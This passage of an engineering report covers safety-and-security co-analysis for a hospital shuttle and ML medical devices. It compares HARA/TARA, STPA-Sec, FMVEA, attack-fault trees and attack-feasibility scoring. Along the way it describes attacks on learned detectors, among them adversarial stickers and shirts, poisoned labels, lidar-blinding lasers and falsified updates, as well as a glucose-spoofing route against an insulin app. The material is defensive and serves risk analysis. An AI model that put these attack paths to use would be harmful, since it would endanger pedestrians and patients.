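The main reply is that blame and prevention are separate questions. A court can hold the driver responsible for a death, and the maker can still change the design so that the next driver is less likely to cause one. A pedestrian hit by an inattentive driver never agreed to the override. The maker also knows more than any driver because it can collect data from the whole fleet, and it can change every car with an update. Outsiders may not be able to check what it has learned. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*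 that European authorities approved Full Self-Driving on the basis of a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed.

Machine builders have long treated known, widespread overrides as a design problem. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards, directs designers to consider why someone would want to defeat an interlock, to reduce those incentives and to make defeat harder. For example, if operators tape down a switch because cleaning takes too long, the designer can add a slow cleaning mode that is safe with the cover open.

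For Autopilot, the reply is stronger than the maker's argument, because evidence from 2022 suggests the check was failing even with drivers who obeyed it. But that doesn't mean makers must prevent every known misuse. A maker should be expected to act if it knows of the misuse (or would with ordinary monitoring), the misuse could seriously injure someone, and a countermeasure exists that wouldn't create a worse danger.

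In the Denver case, a countermeasure that made the cars ignore cones would fail the last condition, because road workers depend on drivers to obey cones. Waymo can still be expected to deal with the consequences, for example by making sure a trapped passenger can quickly reach someone able to help. With the insulin pumps, the person at risk had usually chosen the modification, so offering an authorised version made more sense than only blocking the unofficial one.

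The shuttle's remote operator is a less obvious case. Suppose the shuttle stops and needs clearance 60 times a shift, and 59 of those stops are for leaves or litter. Operators will soon learn to press the button without looking. The manufacturer could see this in its records if the typical time between request and clearance fell from six seconds to one. It should reduce the number of needless requests before adding a written rule that operators must check the screen. Such a rule would make it easier to blame an operator after an injury, even though the manufacturer's records would already have shown that operators weren't following it.

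## Tracing an attack to a hazard

The shuttle's engineers now have a long list of possible attacks, from putting a sticker on a stop sign to falsifying training labels. The safety team has a separate list of hazards. Someone has to connect the two lists by working out how an attack makes the detector give a wrong output, what the planner does with that output, and whether the shuttle then ends up in a state that can injure someone. Without tracing these steps, engineers can't tell which attacks are dangerous or where a protection would stop them.

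### Starting from the hazard or from the asset

Engineers can build the chain from either end. If they start from a hazard, such as "the shuttle moves towards a pedestrian without braking", they ask what could cause it and who could cause it on purpose. If they start from an asset, such as the detector's weights, they ask what would happen if someone stole, changed or disabled it.

Starting from the hazard keeps the work focused on injuries, but tends to miss attacks that do no harm by themselves. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the best-known hazard-first method for leaving out security problems that don't affect safety, such as leaked data. Some of these problems do affect safety later. For example, stealing the detector's weights helps an attacker design a better sticker.

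An engineer who starts from a list of assets will consider theft of the weights, because they are on the list. This approach tends to miss harm that happens while every asset is intact. The stop sign on the delivery road belongs to the hospital, so the manufacturer may not list it as an asset. The list also omits timing. A false object list does no harm while the shuttle is parked, but it could kill someone when a pedestrian is 8 m ahead.

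### HARA and TARA in parallel

A manufacturer that follows both ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 already carries out two analyses, so the simplest method is to run them side by side.

In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the safety team starts with a description of the vehicle's functions and takes these steps:

1. List the ways each function could go wrong, such as braking too late.
2. Combine each one with driving situations, such as approaching a crossing in the rain.
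3. Judge how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still avoid the harm.
4. Write a safety goal for each combination that is risky enough, such as "the shuttle must brake for a pedestrian in its path".

In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the security team starts with the vehicle's electronics and data:

1. List the assets and the damage that would follow if someone compromised each one.
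2. Describe the threats that could cause the damage and the path an attacker would have to follow.
3. Judge how bad the damage would be and how feasible each path is.
4. Decide which risks to reduce, and write security goals for them.

*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework in which the two teams work separately but meet at agreed synchronisation points to exchange information and settle trade-offs. The shuttle's teams could meet three times. At the first meeting, after the first step of each analysis, the security team would mark every asset that could produce one of the dangerous behaviours on the safety team's list. At the second, after the security team has described the attack paths, the safety team would check whether the planner or the emergency-braking channel would stop each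 error before it hurt anyone. At the third, the teams would look for protections that conflict, such as a security measure that delays the detector's reports.

This method typically fails when one team's rating removes an item from consideration before the other team has seen it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when an AI component judges the road suitable. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the HARA put mistaken activation of hands-off driving in the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements. A second analysis, under ISO 21448, found that the same error could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment. A security team that looked only at components above the lowest class would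 never check whether someone could make this one misjudge a road, for example with false lane markings.

Software can help keep the two analyses connected. Fraunhofer IEM (2024), a German research institute, describes a tool that finds where safety and security depend on each other in a vehicle and generates tests from the results.

### STPA-Sec

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. The *STPA Handbook* contrasts it with the traditional approach of examining each component of a system separately. That approach can miss accidents in which every component does what its designers intended but the combination is dangerous.

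William Young and Leveson later extended STPA to deliberate causes and called the result STPA-Sec. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, set out its steps, which are easy to follow for a program that calculates insulin doses:

1. Name the losses to prevent. Here, a patient dies or becomes seriously ill.
2. Name the hazards that could lead to them, such as dangerously low blood sugar.
3. List the control actions, such as injecting insulin.
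4. Work out when each action would be unsafe, such as when the dose is larger than the patient needs.
5. Find what could cause the unsafe action, and set constraints to prevent it.

Analysts use standard prompts for the fourth step. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways an action can be unsafe: the controller takes it in the wrong context, fails to take it when needed, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the fifth step, *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds security prompts such as "tampered feedback" and deliberate congestion of the feedback path.

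STPA-Sec can stop too early when part of the system uses machine learning. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that in every study it surveyed, the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component. An analysis at that level can trace a hazard to the detector's error, but not to the falsified label that caused it. The survey proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, that also covers the stages of a model's development.

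### STPA-Sec for medical devices

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. A research group working on medical devices has tried to automate much of the security version of STPA. Medical devices are a hard case because a learned program often takes its readings from other companies' equipment, and patients or hospitals may connect the parts themselves.

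Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, report on 15 devices authorised in the United States, including insulin-dose calculators, a breast-cancer detector and a program that analyses heart rhythms. They conclude that an attacker could feed false data to 11 of them, with consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. They reached this conclusion by matching published attacks on similar models with known vulnerabilities in connected equipment. For several devices, they had to guess which learning technique the manufacturer used.

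The group also collected more than 1,460 adverse events involving machine-learning devices, reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2015 and 2024. About 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% involved injuries. Around 61% of the reported problems were poor or inaccurate readings or false negatives, in which a device misses something that is there. Someone who falsified readings would cause similar errors, so the reports help trace attacks by showing how such errors affect patients, although they don't show that anyone attacked a device.

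Mitra and colleagues then traced an attack on d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. In their scenario, the attacker enters the patient's home network through an unpatched flaw in the wireless router and changes the glucose readings on their way to the model. The model recommends too much insulin, and the patient or an automatic pump injects it. The attacker has not changed the app or its model, so the app's manufacturer would not find this attack by examining only its own software.

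SAMD, the tool from Hallajiyan and colleagues, automates the search for such scenarios. An analyst supplies a diagram of the system, the device's documents and the type of model. SAMD extracts the technologies named in the documents, such as Wi-Fi or Linux, and looks up the ten most recent known vulnerabilities for each. A language model selects the vulnerabilities that would let an attacker feed the device false data. It then writes an attack scenario for each, from the attacker's first research to the effect on the patient.

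The researchers tried SAMD on d-Nav and four other FDA-cleared devices. The other four measure bone density from CT scans, detect diabetic eye disease, assess embryos, and read pulse and breathing from video. SAMD retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and flagged 57 as relevant, of which the researchers confirmed 36, or 63%. They also checked 22 of the 108 that SAMD had rejected and found none that were relevant. That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because if a dozen of the 108 were relevant, a random sample of 22 would still include none of them about one time in 20. For the eye-disease program, SAMD took about three minutes, and the researchers estimate that a person would have needed five and a half hours.

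The paper reports that 95.3% of the attack scenarios were accurate, but this figure is the average of five device scores, and one device had only a single scenario. Counting each scenario equally gives 32 out of 36, or 89%. Two other language models judged accuracy by checking whether the steps fitted the device and the vulnerability, which is weaker evidence than carrying out the attack. SAMD starts from recorded vulnerabilities in equipment, so it would probably not list an attack in which someone puts a printed pattern in view of the camera that measures breathing.

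### Failure-mode analysis with vulnerabilities

The US Department of Defense developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) around 1950 to make military equipment more reliable. Analysts list in a table how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues added attacks to this table in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* and called the method FMVEA, where the V stands for vulnerabilities.

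The analysts first list the components, their functions and the connections between them. They write down each component's failure modes (the ways it can break) and threat modes (the ways someone can attack it). The threat modes come from a Microsoft checklist: pretending to be someone else, tampering with data, denying responsibility for an action, disclosing information, blocking a service, and gaining extra privileges. The analysts then record what each mode would do to the system, how severe that would be, which vulnerability makes it possible and how likely it is.

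The paper's example is an engine test stand. If an attacker impersonates a measuring device, the effects range from unnecessary maintenance, which the paper rates as marginal, to conflicting settings that could destroy the engine and the stand, which it rates as catastrophic. The paper rates the capture of a user's password as insignificant because it does no immediate damage, but notes that the password could be the first step in a further attack.

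That low rating shows how the method typically fails. FMVEA examines one cause at a time, so it can miss attacks that need several steps, as Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge. For the shuttle, it would work well on the connection between the detector and the planner, where someone might forge, delay or block the object list. It would work less well on an attack in which someone steals a password, uses it to get into the build computers and alters an update.

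### Attack-fault trees and SAFT-GT

A fault tree has the hazard at the top and branches downwards into causes. Any one cause is enough under an OR gate, while all of them have to occur under an AND gate. An attack tree has the same form, but with the attacker's goal at the top. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine the two by attaching an attack tree beneath any fault that an attacker could cause. In its example, a drone can hit a person if control messages get lost, and an attacker can cause this loss by flooding the network with traffic. Steiner's doctoral thesis on embedded systems also adds security problems to fault trees.

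Suppose the shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the emergency-braking channel fails one time in 10,000. The shuttle hits the pedestrian only if both happen, so they sit under an AND gate. If they are independent, the probability is

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.

A laser that drowns out the lidar would defeat both protections at once. If someone uses one in 1 of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian, the total rises to about 101 in 10 million. But if an analyst draws the laser separately under each protection and treats the two entries as independent, the calculation gives only 1.1 in 10 million, which leaves out almost all of the added risk. The figure for the laser is invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. Even without a figure, a correctly drawn tree shows that one event bypasses the AND gate.

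Large combined trees are difficult to draw by hand. SAFT-GT, the set of tools that Pekaric and colleagues built, generates them while a system is running:

1. Safety experts draw the fault trees and mark the events that an attack could cause.
2. The tools find out which programs are running, how they exchange data and which software packages they use.
3. They search a public database for known vulnerabilities in those packages, build attack trees from them and attach these to the fault trees.
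4. They calculate the average time until the hazard occurs, which the system's control software can use when deciding, for example, whether the drone should fly home.

In a laboratory test on a drone, SAFT-GT identified 77 relevant vulnerabilities. A tree for "the drone injures someone" grew from 33 nodes to 1,845, partly because the researchers kept doubtful matches to see whether the tools could handle large trees. A full run took about 15 minutes. The researchers held a workshop with seven experts, who had more experience in safety than in security. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral. They had watched presentations but not used the tools. The evaluation measured speed and collected opinions, but didn't test whether the trees contained the right attacks.

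The calculated times need careful interpretation. SAFT-GT takes a public estimate *p* of the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days and converts it into a daily rate, −ln(1 − *p*)/30. If *p* is 10%, the rate is 0.0035 a day and the average wait is 285 days. But *p* refers to exploitation anywhere in the world, so 285 days isn't the expected time until someone attacks a particular drone. Pekaric and colleagues recommend looking only at how the calculated time changes. They write that a falling time means a safer system, but this seems to be a mistake, because a shorter time until the hazard is worse.

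SAFT-GT also relies on a database of recorded vulnerabilities, so an expert has to add by hand any attack that isn't in it, such as putting a sticker on a stop sign.

### Three methods on one boat

*A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021) notes that only a few studies have compared methods like these empirically. Torkildson and colleagues made one such comparison using ReVolt, a three-metre model ship that people still controlled remotely. They applied FMVEA, then STPA with STPA-Sec, and finally CHASSIS, in which analysts describe a system's intended uses and then how each could go wrong or be abused.

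FMVEA took 55 hours, CHASSIS 82.5, and STPA with STPA-Sec 105. The STPA total includes 23 hours spent on countermeasures, and the FMVEA total has no such entry, so the gap between those two is smaller than it looks. The FMVEA also covered only the ship's main computer.

The methods found different kinds of problems. FMVEA mostly found failures and attacks that affect one component, such as a jammed wireless link. STPA found problems between components or people, such as someone launching the ship while the dock was closed to it because other ships were leaving. CHASSIS found dangerous sequences, such as an operator giving commands before completing the safety procedures while the ship was responding late. The paper concludes that STPA-Sec and CHASSIS help analysts find more hazards than FMVEA, but it gives examples instead of counts. It also describes all three methods as insufficient for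 a system that learns.

| Method | Input | Output | Effort | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARA and TARA in parallel | Functions and driving situations; assets and threats | Safety goals and security goals | Two full analyses, plus meetings | One team's rating removes an item before the other team sees it |
| STPA-Sec | Losses, and a diagram of what controls what | Unsafe control actions, their causes, and constraints | 105 hours on the boat, including ordinary STPA | Misses security problems that affect no control action; may treat a learned model as a single block |
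| FMVEA | Components and their connections | A table of failures and attacks, ranked by risk | 55 hours on the boat's main computer | Misses attacks with several steps |
| Attack-fault trees | Hazards, their causes and possible attacks | Combinations of faults and attacks that lead to each hazard | Slow by hand; 15 minutes of computing for the drone, after experts had drawn the fault trees | Treats a shared cause as independent; omits unrecorded attacks |

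For the shuttle, STPA-Sec suits the path from the sensors to the brakes, where the danger depends on timing and on how several parts interact. FMVEA takes less effort and suits checks of individual connections and computers. The quality of all these analyses also depends on the analyst's skill, as Gleirscher and colleagues point out about structured analysis in general.

### The shuttle, from loss to constraints

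The first four steps of STPA-Sec give the following chain for the shuttle:

- **Loss:** a pedestrian is struck.
- **Hazard:** the shuttle is moving, and a pedestrian in its path is closer than the distance it needs to stop.
- **Control action:** the planner commands braking.
- **Unsafe control action:** braking not commanded when a pedestrian in the shuttle's path is about to come within 8 m.

A full analysis would also cover braking that comes too late, ends too soon or happens for no reason. For example, if the detector first reports the pedestrian at 6 m, ordinary braking slows the shuttle only to about 12 km/h before it hits them.

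A working planner will fail to brake only if the object list is wrong or out of date. Either can happen by accident. The detector might miss a pedestrian who is crouching to tie a shoe, because the training data contained few crouching people. Or the shuttle's computer might be overloaded, so that the planner uses a list that is one second old, and the shuttle has travelled 5.6 m since the list was made.

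Two public catalogues can help an analyst think of deliberate causes. One, the 2025 NIST survey by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls, such as the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs during use. The analyst can ask what an attacker could do with each. Someone who controls the inputs could wear the printed shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. A dishonest labeller, who controls some of the training data, could delete the boxes around pedestrians carrying umbrellas. The survey also covers inputs that make a model run slowly, which an attacker could use to cause the overload.

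MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the other catalogue, ATLAS. It groups techniques for attacking AI by the attacker's goal at each stage, from reconnaissance to the final impact, and includes case studies. It is most useful for filling in the earlier steps. To design the shirt, for example, an attacker would first need a copy of the detector or a similar public model, and then a way to test the pattern.

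The analyst can't determine from either catalogue whether an error would last long enough for the shuttle to hit someone. Both catalogues also concentrate on attacks against AI, so an analyst who relied on them alone could overlook the third deliberate cause, a laser that drowns out the lidar. This is the most dangerous of the five causes because it also defeats the emergency-braking channel. The channel should still stop the shuttle in the other four cases, provided the overload doesn't affect it.

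| Cause | Constraint for the safety team | Constraint for the security team |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental: the detector misses a crouching pedestrian | The detector must report pedestrians in every listed posture before the shuttle has to brake. | Tell the safety team about any way to produce the same error on purpose. |
| Accidental: the object list is out of date | The shuttle must brake if the newest list is more than 0.2 seconds old. | No outsider may be able to overload the computer. |
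| Deliberate: a printed shirt hides its wearer | The shuttle must stop for a solid object in its path even if the detector doesn't report it. | Keep a current collection of such patterns for testing. |
| Deliberate: a labeller deletes boxes around pedestrians with umbrellas | No version of the detector may go into service if it misses pedestrians carrying common objects. | No one may be able to change labels without a second person checking them. |
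| Deliberate: a laser drowns out the lidar | The shuttle must stop if it can no longer rely on the lidar. | Find out which laser attacks leave the lidar's data looking normal, and tell the safety team. |

The 0.2-second limit also affects the first constraint. The shuttle can travel another 1.1 m in that time, so the detector has to report a pedestrian at about 9 m instead of 8 m.

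## Rating the risk when the cause is a person's choice

The shuttle's manufacturer can't meet every constraint at once, so it has to decide which threats to work on first. For accidental causes, safety engineers multiply a hazard's estimated frequency by the estimated severity of the injuries it would cause. For a falsified label or a sticker on a sign, the frequency depends on what people choose to do.

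### Severity times probability

The product of severity and frequency is the average harm to expect in a year, which lets engineers compare frequent minor injuries with rare deaths. Suppose a fault makes the shuttle ignore brake commands for one second, ten times a year at random moments, and someone is dangerously close in front of it 0.1% of the time. The two coincide

10 × 0.001 = 0.01 times a year,

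or about once a century. If someone learns to trigger the fault by radio, they can wait until a pedestrian steps out, and the 0.001 becomes 1. Ten attempts a year now produce ten dangerous moments, 1,000 times as many as before, although nothing about the shuttle has changed.

An attacker can also repeat whatever works, as with the sticker that makes the detector miss the stop sign 40 times a day. Ladkin, the critic of IEC TR 63069, points out in *The Notion of Security Risk* that if engineers accepted a hazard because they expected a protective device to malfunction once a year, their analysis no longer holds once an intruder makes it malfunction every day.

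### Whether an attack has a probability

Ladkin concludes that engineers should not assign probabilities to attacks at all, because whether someone uses a known weakness depends on motives and opportunities that can change overnight while the engineering stays the same. He gives the example of a would-be attacker who has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to do some damage.

He would instead record how few barriers remain, on five levels:

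1. Nobody knows about the weakness.
2. Someone knows about it, but nobody has a way to use it.
3. A working attack exists.
4. The attacker also has a way to get it into the system.
5. The attack is installed and only has to run.

Engineers would combine the level with the severity of the hazard. A sticker can reach level 3 at most, because it works from outside the shuttle and requires no installation. Once a working pattern exists, no technical barrier remains. A falsified update has to pass through all five levels.

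Cusimano and Gale disagree in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (2018). They accept that likelihood is hard to estimate but point out that the people who protect the Olympic Games have to start from some estimate. They propose splitting likelihood into parts that an analyst can judge separately. FAIR, one framework they describe, divides it into how often an attacker comes into contact with the system, how likely the attacker is to act, how capable the attacker is and how strongly the system resists. IEC 61511, the process-plant standard, also requires engineers who follow it to describe the likelihood of security events.

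Cusimano and Gale also concede that there is no database of cyberattack frequencies, and that the likelihoods in their method mainly rank threats. A ranking is useful, but it can't be multiplied by severity or compared with a target such as one failure in a billion hours. They therefore disagree with Ladkin less than it first appears.

Whether a rate can be estimated seems to depend on the kind of act. Denver police counted about 30 incidents in which one man obstructed Waymo's taxis, which gives the company a rough rate for that man in that city. A manufacturer could collect similar counts for blocked shuttles. Nobody has such a record for falsified detector updates, so a number such as "once in 10,000 years" would only be a guess.

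### Describing the attacker instead

Vehicle security engineers replace probability with attack feasibility, a rating of how easily someone could carry out an attack. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) defines risk in terms of feasibility and impact. Feasibility does not measure whether anyone wants to attack, so a feasible attack may never happen.

The industrial standard IEC 62443 works from the attacker's capability. The plant's owner divides the plant into zones and chooses a target security level for each:

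- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation.
- Level 3 protects against sophisticated attacks by people with moderate resources and motivation who know industrial control systems.
- Level 4 protects against similar attacks by people with extensive resources and strong motivation.

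The shuttle's manufacturer might choose level 3 for its update servers and level 2 for the display at a passenger stop. The scheme doesn't fit the stop sign well, because the sign isn't in any zone the manufacturer controls.

Nuclear regulators decide in advance what kind of attackers a plant has to withstand. This description, called a design-basis threat, covers the attackers' numbers, weapons, skills and any help from insiders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes an outline, which includes cyberattacks, and keeps the details secret. Operators have to show that their protection would hold against such an attack, rather than estimate how likely it is, and mock attacks can test that protection. US rules don't require operators to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, so the government is responsible for defending against those.

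A design-basis threat for the shuttle might be two people with a month to prepare, a printer, a laser and no inside help. Testers could then try to stage such an attack, whereas they couldn't test an estimated probability of attack in this way. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and a third conspirator or a second month would fall outside it. A manufacturer that writes its own threat may also be tempted to define one that its existing protection can already withstand, whereas a nuclear operator has to accept the one its regulator sets.

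### Adding up the points

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe one way to rate feasibility. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists three that it allows. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, assigns points for what an attack requires, so more points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the example values from an annex of the standard:

| Factor | Points |
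|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the weakness and to develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

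A sum of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Two threats to the shuttle have the same impact rating, "severe", because either could kill someone. In the first, a sticker makes the detector miss the stop sign. In the second, intruders break into the manufacturer's build computers and replace the detector with one that ignores pedestrians. The manufacturer then signs the replacement and sends it out. The points below are one analyst's plausible choices.

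| Factor | Sticker on the sign | Falsified update |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4: a month to design a pattern and try it out | 17: six months to get in and prepare the detector |
| Expertise | 6: one machine-learning expert | 8: experts in machine learning and in network intrusion |
| Knowledge | 0: a public model is a good enough substitute | 7: how the manufacturer builds and signs releases |
| Window | 1: anyone can reach the sign, but a guard may remove the sticker | 4: access lasts until someone notices the intruders |
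| Equipment | 0: a printer | 0: ordinary computers |
| **Sum** | **11, high** | **36, very low** |

The standard's example risk matrix combines feasibility with impact to give a risk value from 1 to 5. For severe impact, the value is 5 at high feasibility, 4 at medium, 3 at low and 2 at very low. The sticker gets a 5 and the falsified update a 2. Breier and Hou write that companies commonly reduce only risks rated 3 or higher, so such a company would address the sticker but not the update.

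### How much depends on the analyst

The sticker's rating depends heavily on the zero for knowledge. If patterns designed on a public model don't fool the shuttle, the attacker needs the detector's exact weights, which are strictly confidential. Needing them adds 11 points and brings the sum to 22, or low feasibility. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, rates 35 published attack papers with an adapted version of the method. It gives one sticker attack a risk of 2 out of 5, partly because the attack requires full knowledge of the model. Some attacks that project light or images score 5 because they don't require that knowledge. The survey leaves out elapsed time and treats the distance to the camera as the window of opportunity, so its sums aren't comparable with the shuttle's.

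The standard's simplest method could reverse the shuttle's ranking. The rating is based only on how the attacker reaches the target, so attacks over a network are rated high and attacks that need physical access are rated very low. An analyst who counts the sticker as physical access would rate it very low, and would rate the update high because someone could falsify it over a network.

The third method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software weaknesses:

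*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

The four factors represent the attacker's route, the attack's complexity, the privileges it needs and whether it needs help from a user. For physical access, *V* is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so *E* can't exceed 0.91. Scores up to 1.05 count as very low. Breier and Hou point out that both methods therefore give every physical attack the lowest rating, even when the target has no protection.

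The points method avoids that error, but its result depends on who the attacker is and what others have already published. Breier and Hou consider an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a vehicle's computer while it checks an update. The first person to do this may need six months, so the total is 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 27, which is rated very low. Once the procedure is public, an owner attacking their own vehicle needs about a week, and the total falls to 11, which is rated high. The total is 15 (medium) for someone in a repair workshop and 21 (low) for a stranger. The same attack on the same chip can therefore receive any of the four ratings. Breier and Hou recommend rating attacks for a follower who copies a known method, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade.

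The point values are a convention. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives a version of the scale with 10 points instead of 17 for up to six months. That change alone lowers the first electromagnetic attack's score from 27 to 20 and moves its rating from very low to low. Breier and Hou also cite engineers in the car industry who found that the method gives inconsistent results, particularly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. The sums help show an analyst's assumptions, but a difference of two or three points means little.

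### One vehicle or the whole fleet

The sticker affects shuttles at one crossing. If the manufacturer operates 40 shuttles, a falsified update could reach all of them in one night. The impact rating doesn't show this difference, because its highest safety category is life-threatening or fatal injury, regardless of how many people are hurt or killed.

If the sticker causes one collision and the update causes 40, the update is the greater risk whenever it is more than one-fortieth as likely as the sticker. This would be easy to check with known probabilities, but it can't be checked from the points, because sums of 36 and 11 don't correspond to any ratio of probabilities.

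There are good reasons to deal with the sticker first, since one person could place it next week and a map of the campus's stop signs may be a cheap remedy. But the falsified update could do more damage than 40 separate collisions, because every shuttle may fail on the same morning, before anyone has understood the first accident. If a sticker causes an accident, the hospital can remove it and warn other sites. A published sticker design can also spread, but someone still has to put each copy on a sign.

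Breier and Hou treat the fleet separately without inventing a probability. They ask whether an attack's effect is limited to one vehicle or extends further, for example because every vehicle shares the same secret or because the attack defeats a check that other protections depend on. If the effect extends further and the impact is major or severe, the company has to show by testing that the system resists the attack, and the analyst gives no credit for that resistance until it does. In their worked example, an open maintenance port exposes a secret shared by every vehicle of one type. Their method gives this a risk value of 4, compared with 1 under the two simpler methods.

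They designed the rule for hardware attacks and exclude supply-chain tampering, but the reasoning also applies to the shuttle's update. Its "very low" rating rests on the claim that the build computers could resist skilled intruders for months, and if that claim is wrong, all 40 shuttles are affected. The manufacturer can therefore deal with the sticker first, but it shouldn't drop the update from its list until it has tested the claim.

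A planned supplement to ISO/SAE 21434 would let the manufacturer put such a demand into a contract. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes a "targeted attack feasibility", the rating an attack should have once the protections are in place. A customer could require that falsifying an update have a feasibility of "low" or below. Wooderson expected publication in early 2026, but Breier and Hou still described the document as under publication that October.

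### When AI tools make an attack easier

Software that writes attack programs can reduce the time and expertise an intrusion needs. It doesn't directly change the manufacturer's secrecy or how long intruders can stay unnoticed, so the 11 points for the update's other three factors remain.

| Assumption about the falsified update | Time | Expertise | Other factors | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
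|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI tools | 17 | 8 | 11 | 36 | Very low | 2 |
| A month is enough | 4 | 8 | 11 | 23 | Low | 3 |
| A month and one expert are enough | 4 | 6 | 11 | 21 | Low | 3 |
| A month and one proficient person are enough | 4 | 3 | 11 | 18 | Medium | 4 |

Most of the change comes from the 13-point gap between the scores for one month and six months. If the tools cut the work from six months to two, the sum wouldn't change.

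Official warnings support a reduction but give no figures for it. The most detailed is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an advisory that five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published in August 2026. It concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run pumps, valves and other industrial equipment. The agencies observed attackers looking for controllers exposed to the internet and using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to read and write data on them. The targeted models include safety controllers. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required".

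They infer that the attackers are probably preparing for later disruption. They fear that someone will manipulate safety interlocks or emergency shutdown systems and injure workers, but the advisory doesn't report that this has happened. A summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

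Later reports describe actual intrusions. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA reports responding to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their work. The victims included operators of critical infrastructure. CISA found that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected.

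Four days later, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. One tool, ARTEX, appeared in July as open-source software for security testing, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. Its removal from GitHub in October did little to stop its spread. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control pages on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal, although some belong to legitimate researchers.

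Claims that attacks will get worse are forecasts. For example, Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division told CyberScoop in September that the wave of AI-enabled attacks had probably not yet peaked.

There is better evidence that AI makes attacks faster than that it lets less skilled people carry them out. *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) connects the August campaign with earlier warnings about Iranian hackers. If that connection is right, the attackers may already have had expert help, so the campaign doesn't show that a novice could have done the same. *GARAGE* (2026) tested whether language models could reconstruct four real attacks on vehicles after researchers had removed all direct information about them. The commercial models averaged 59 out of 100, and an expert still had to check whether an attack would really work, though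 stronger models have appeared since.

None of these warnings describes an attack on an AI component or a falsified model update, so applying them to the shuttle is an inference. The two middle rows of the table seem the most defensible today. They raise the risk value to 3, which is high enough that a company with the usual threshold would act. The last row is a sensible assumption for planning, because the shuttle will be in service for years and the tools are improving.

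Security levels and design-basis threats need the same review. Level 2 of IEC 62443 covers attackers with general skills and few resources. These attackers can now attempt some attacks that once required a specialist, so last year's measures for level 2 may no longer be sufficient.

If AI tools let a proficient person design the sticker in a week, its sum would fall from 11 to 5, and many more people could carry out the attack. Its risk value would stay at 5, because its feasibility was already rated "high".

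## Designing the system so that a deceived model does not cause harm

The shuttle's manufacturer can't keep stickers off the hospital's signs, and hardening the detector won't stop every attack. The rest of the shuttle therefore has to prevent injuries when the detector is wrong, even if an attacker chose the error and when it would happen.

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

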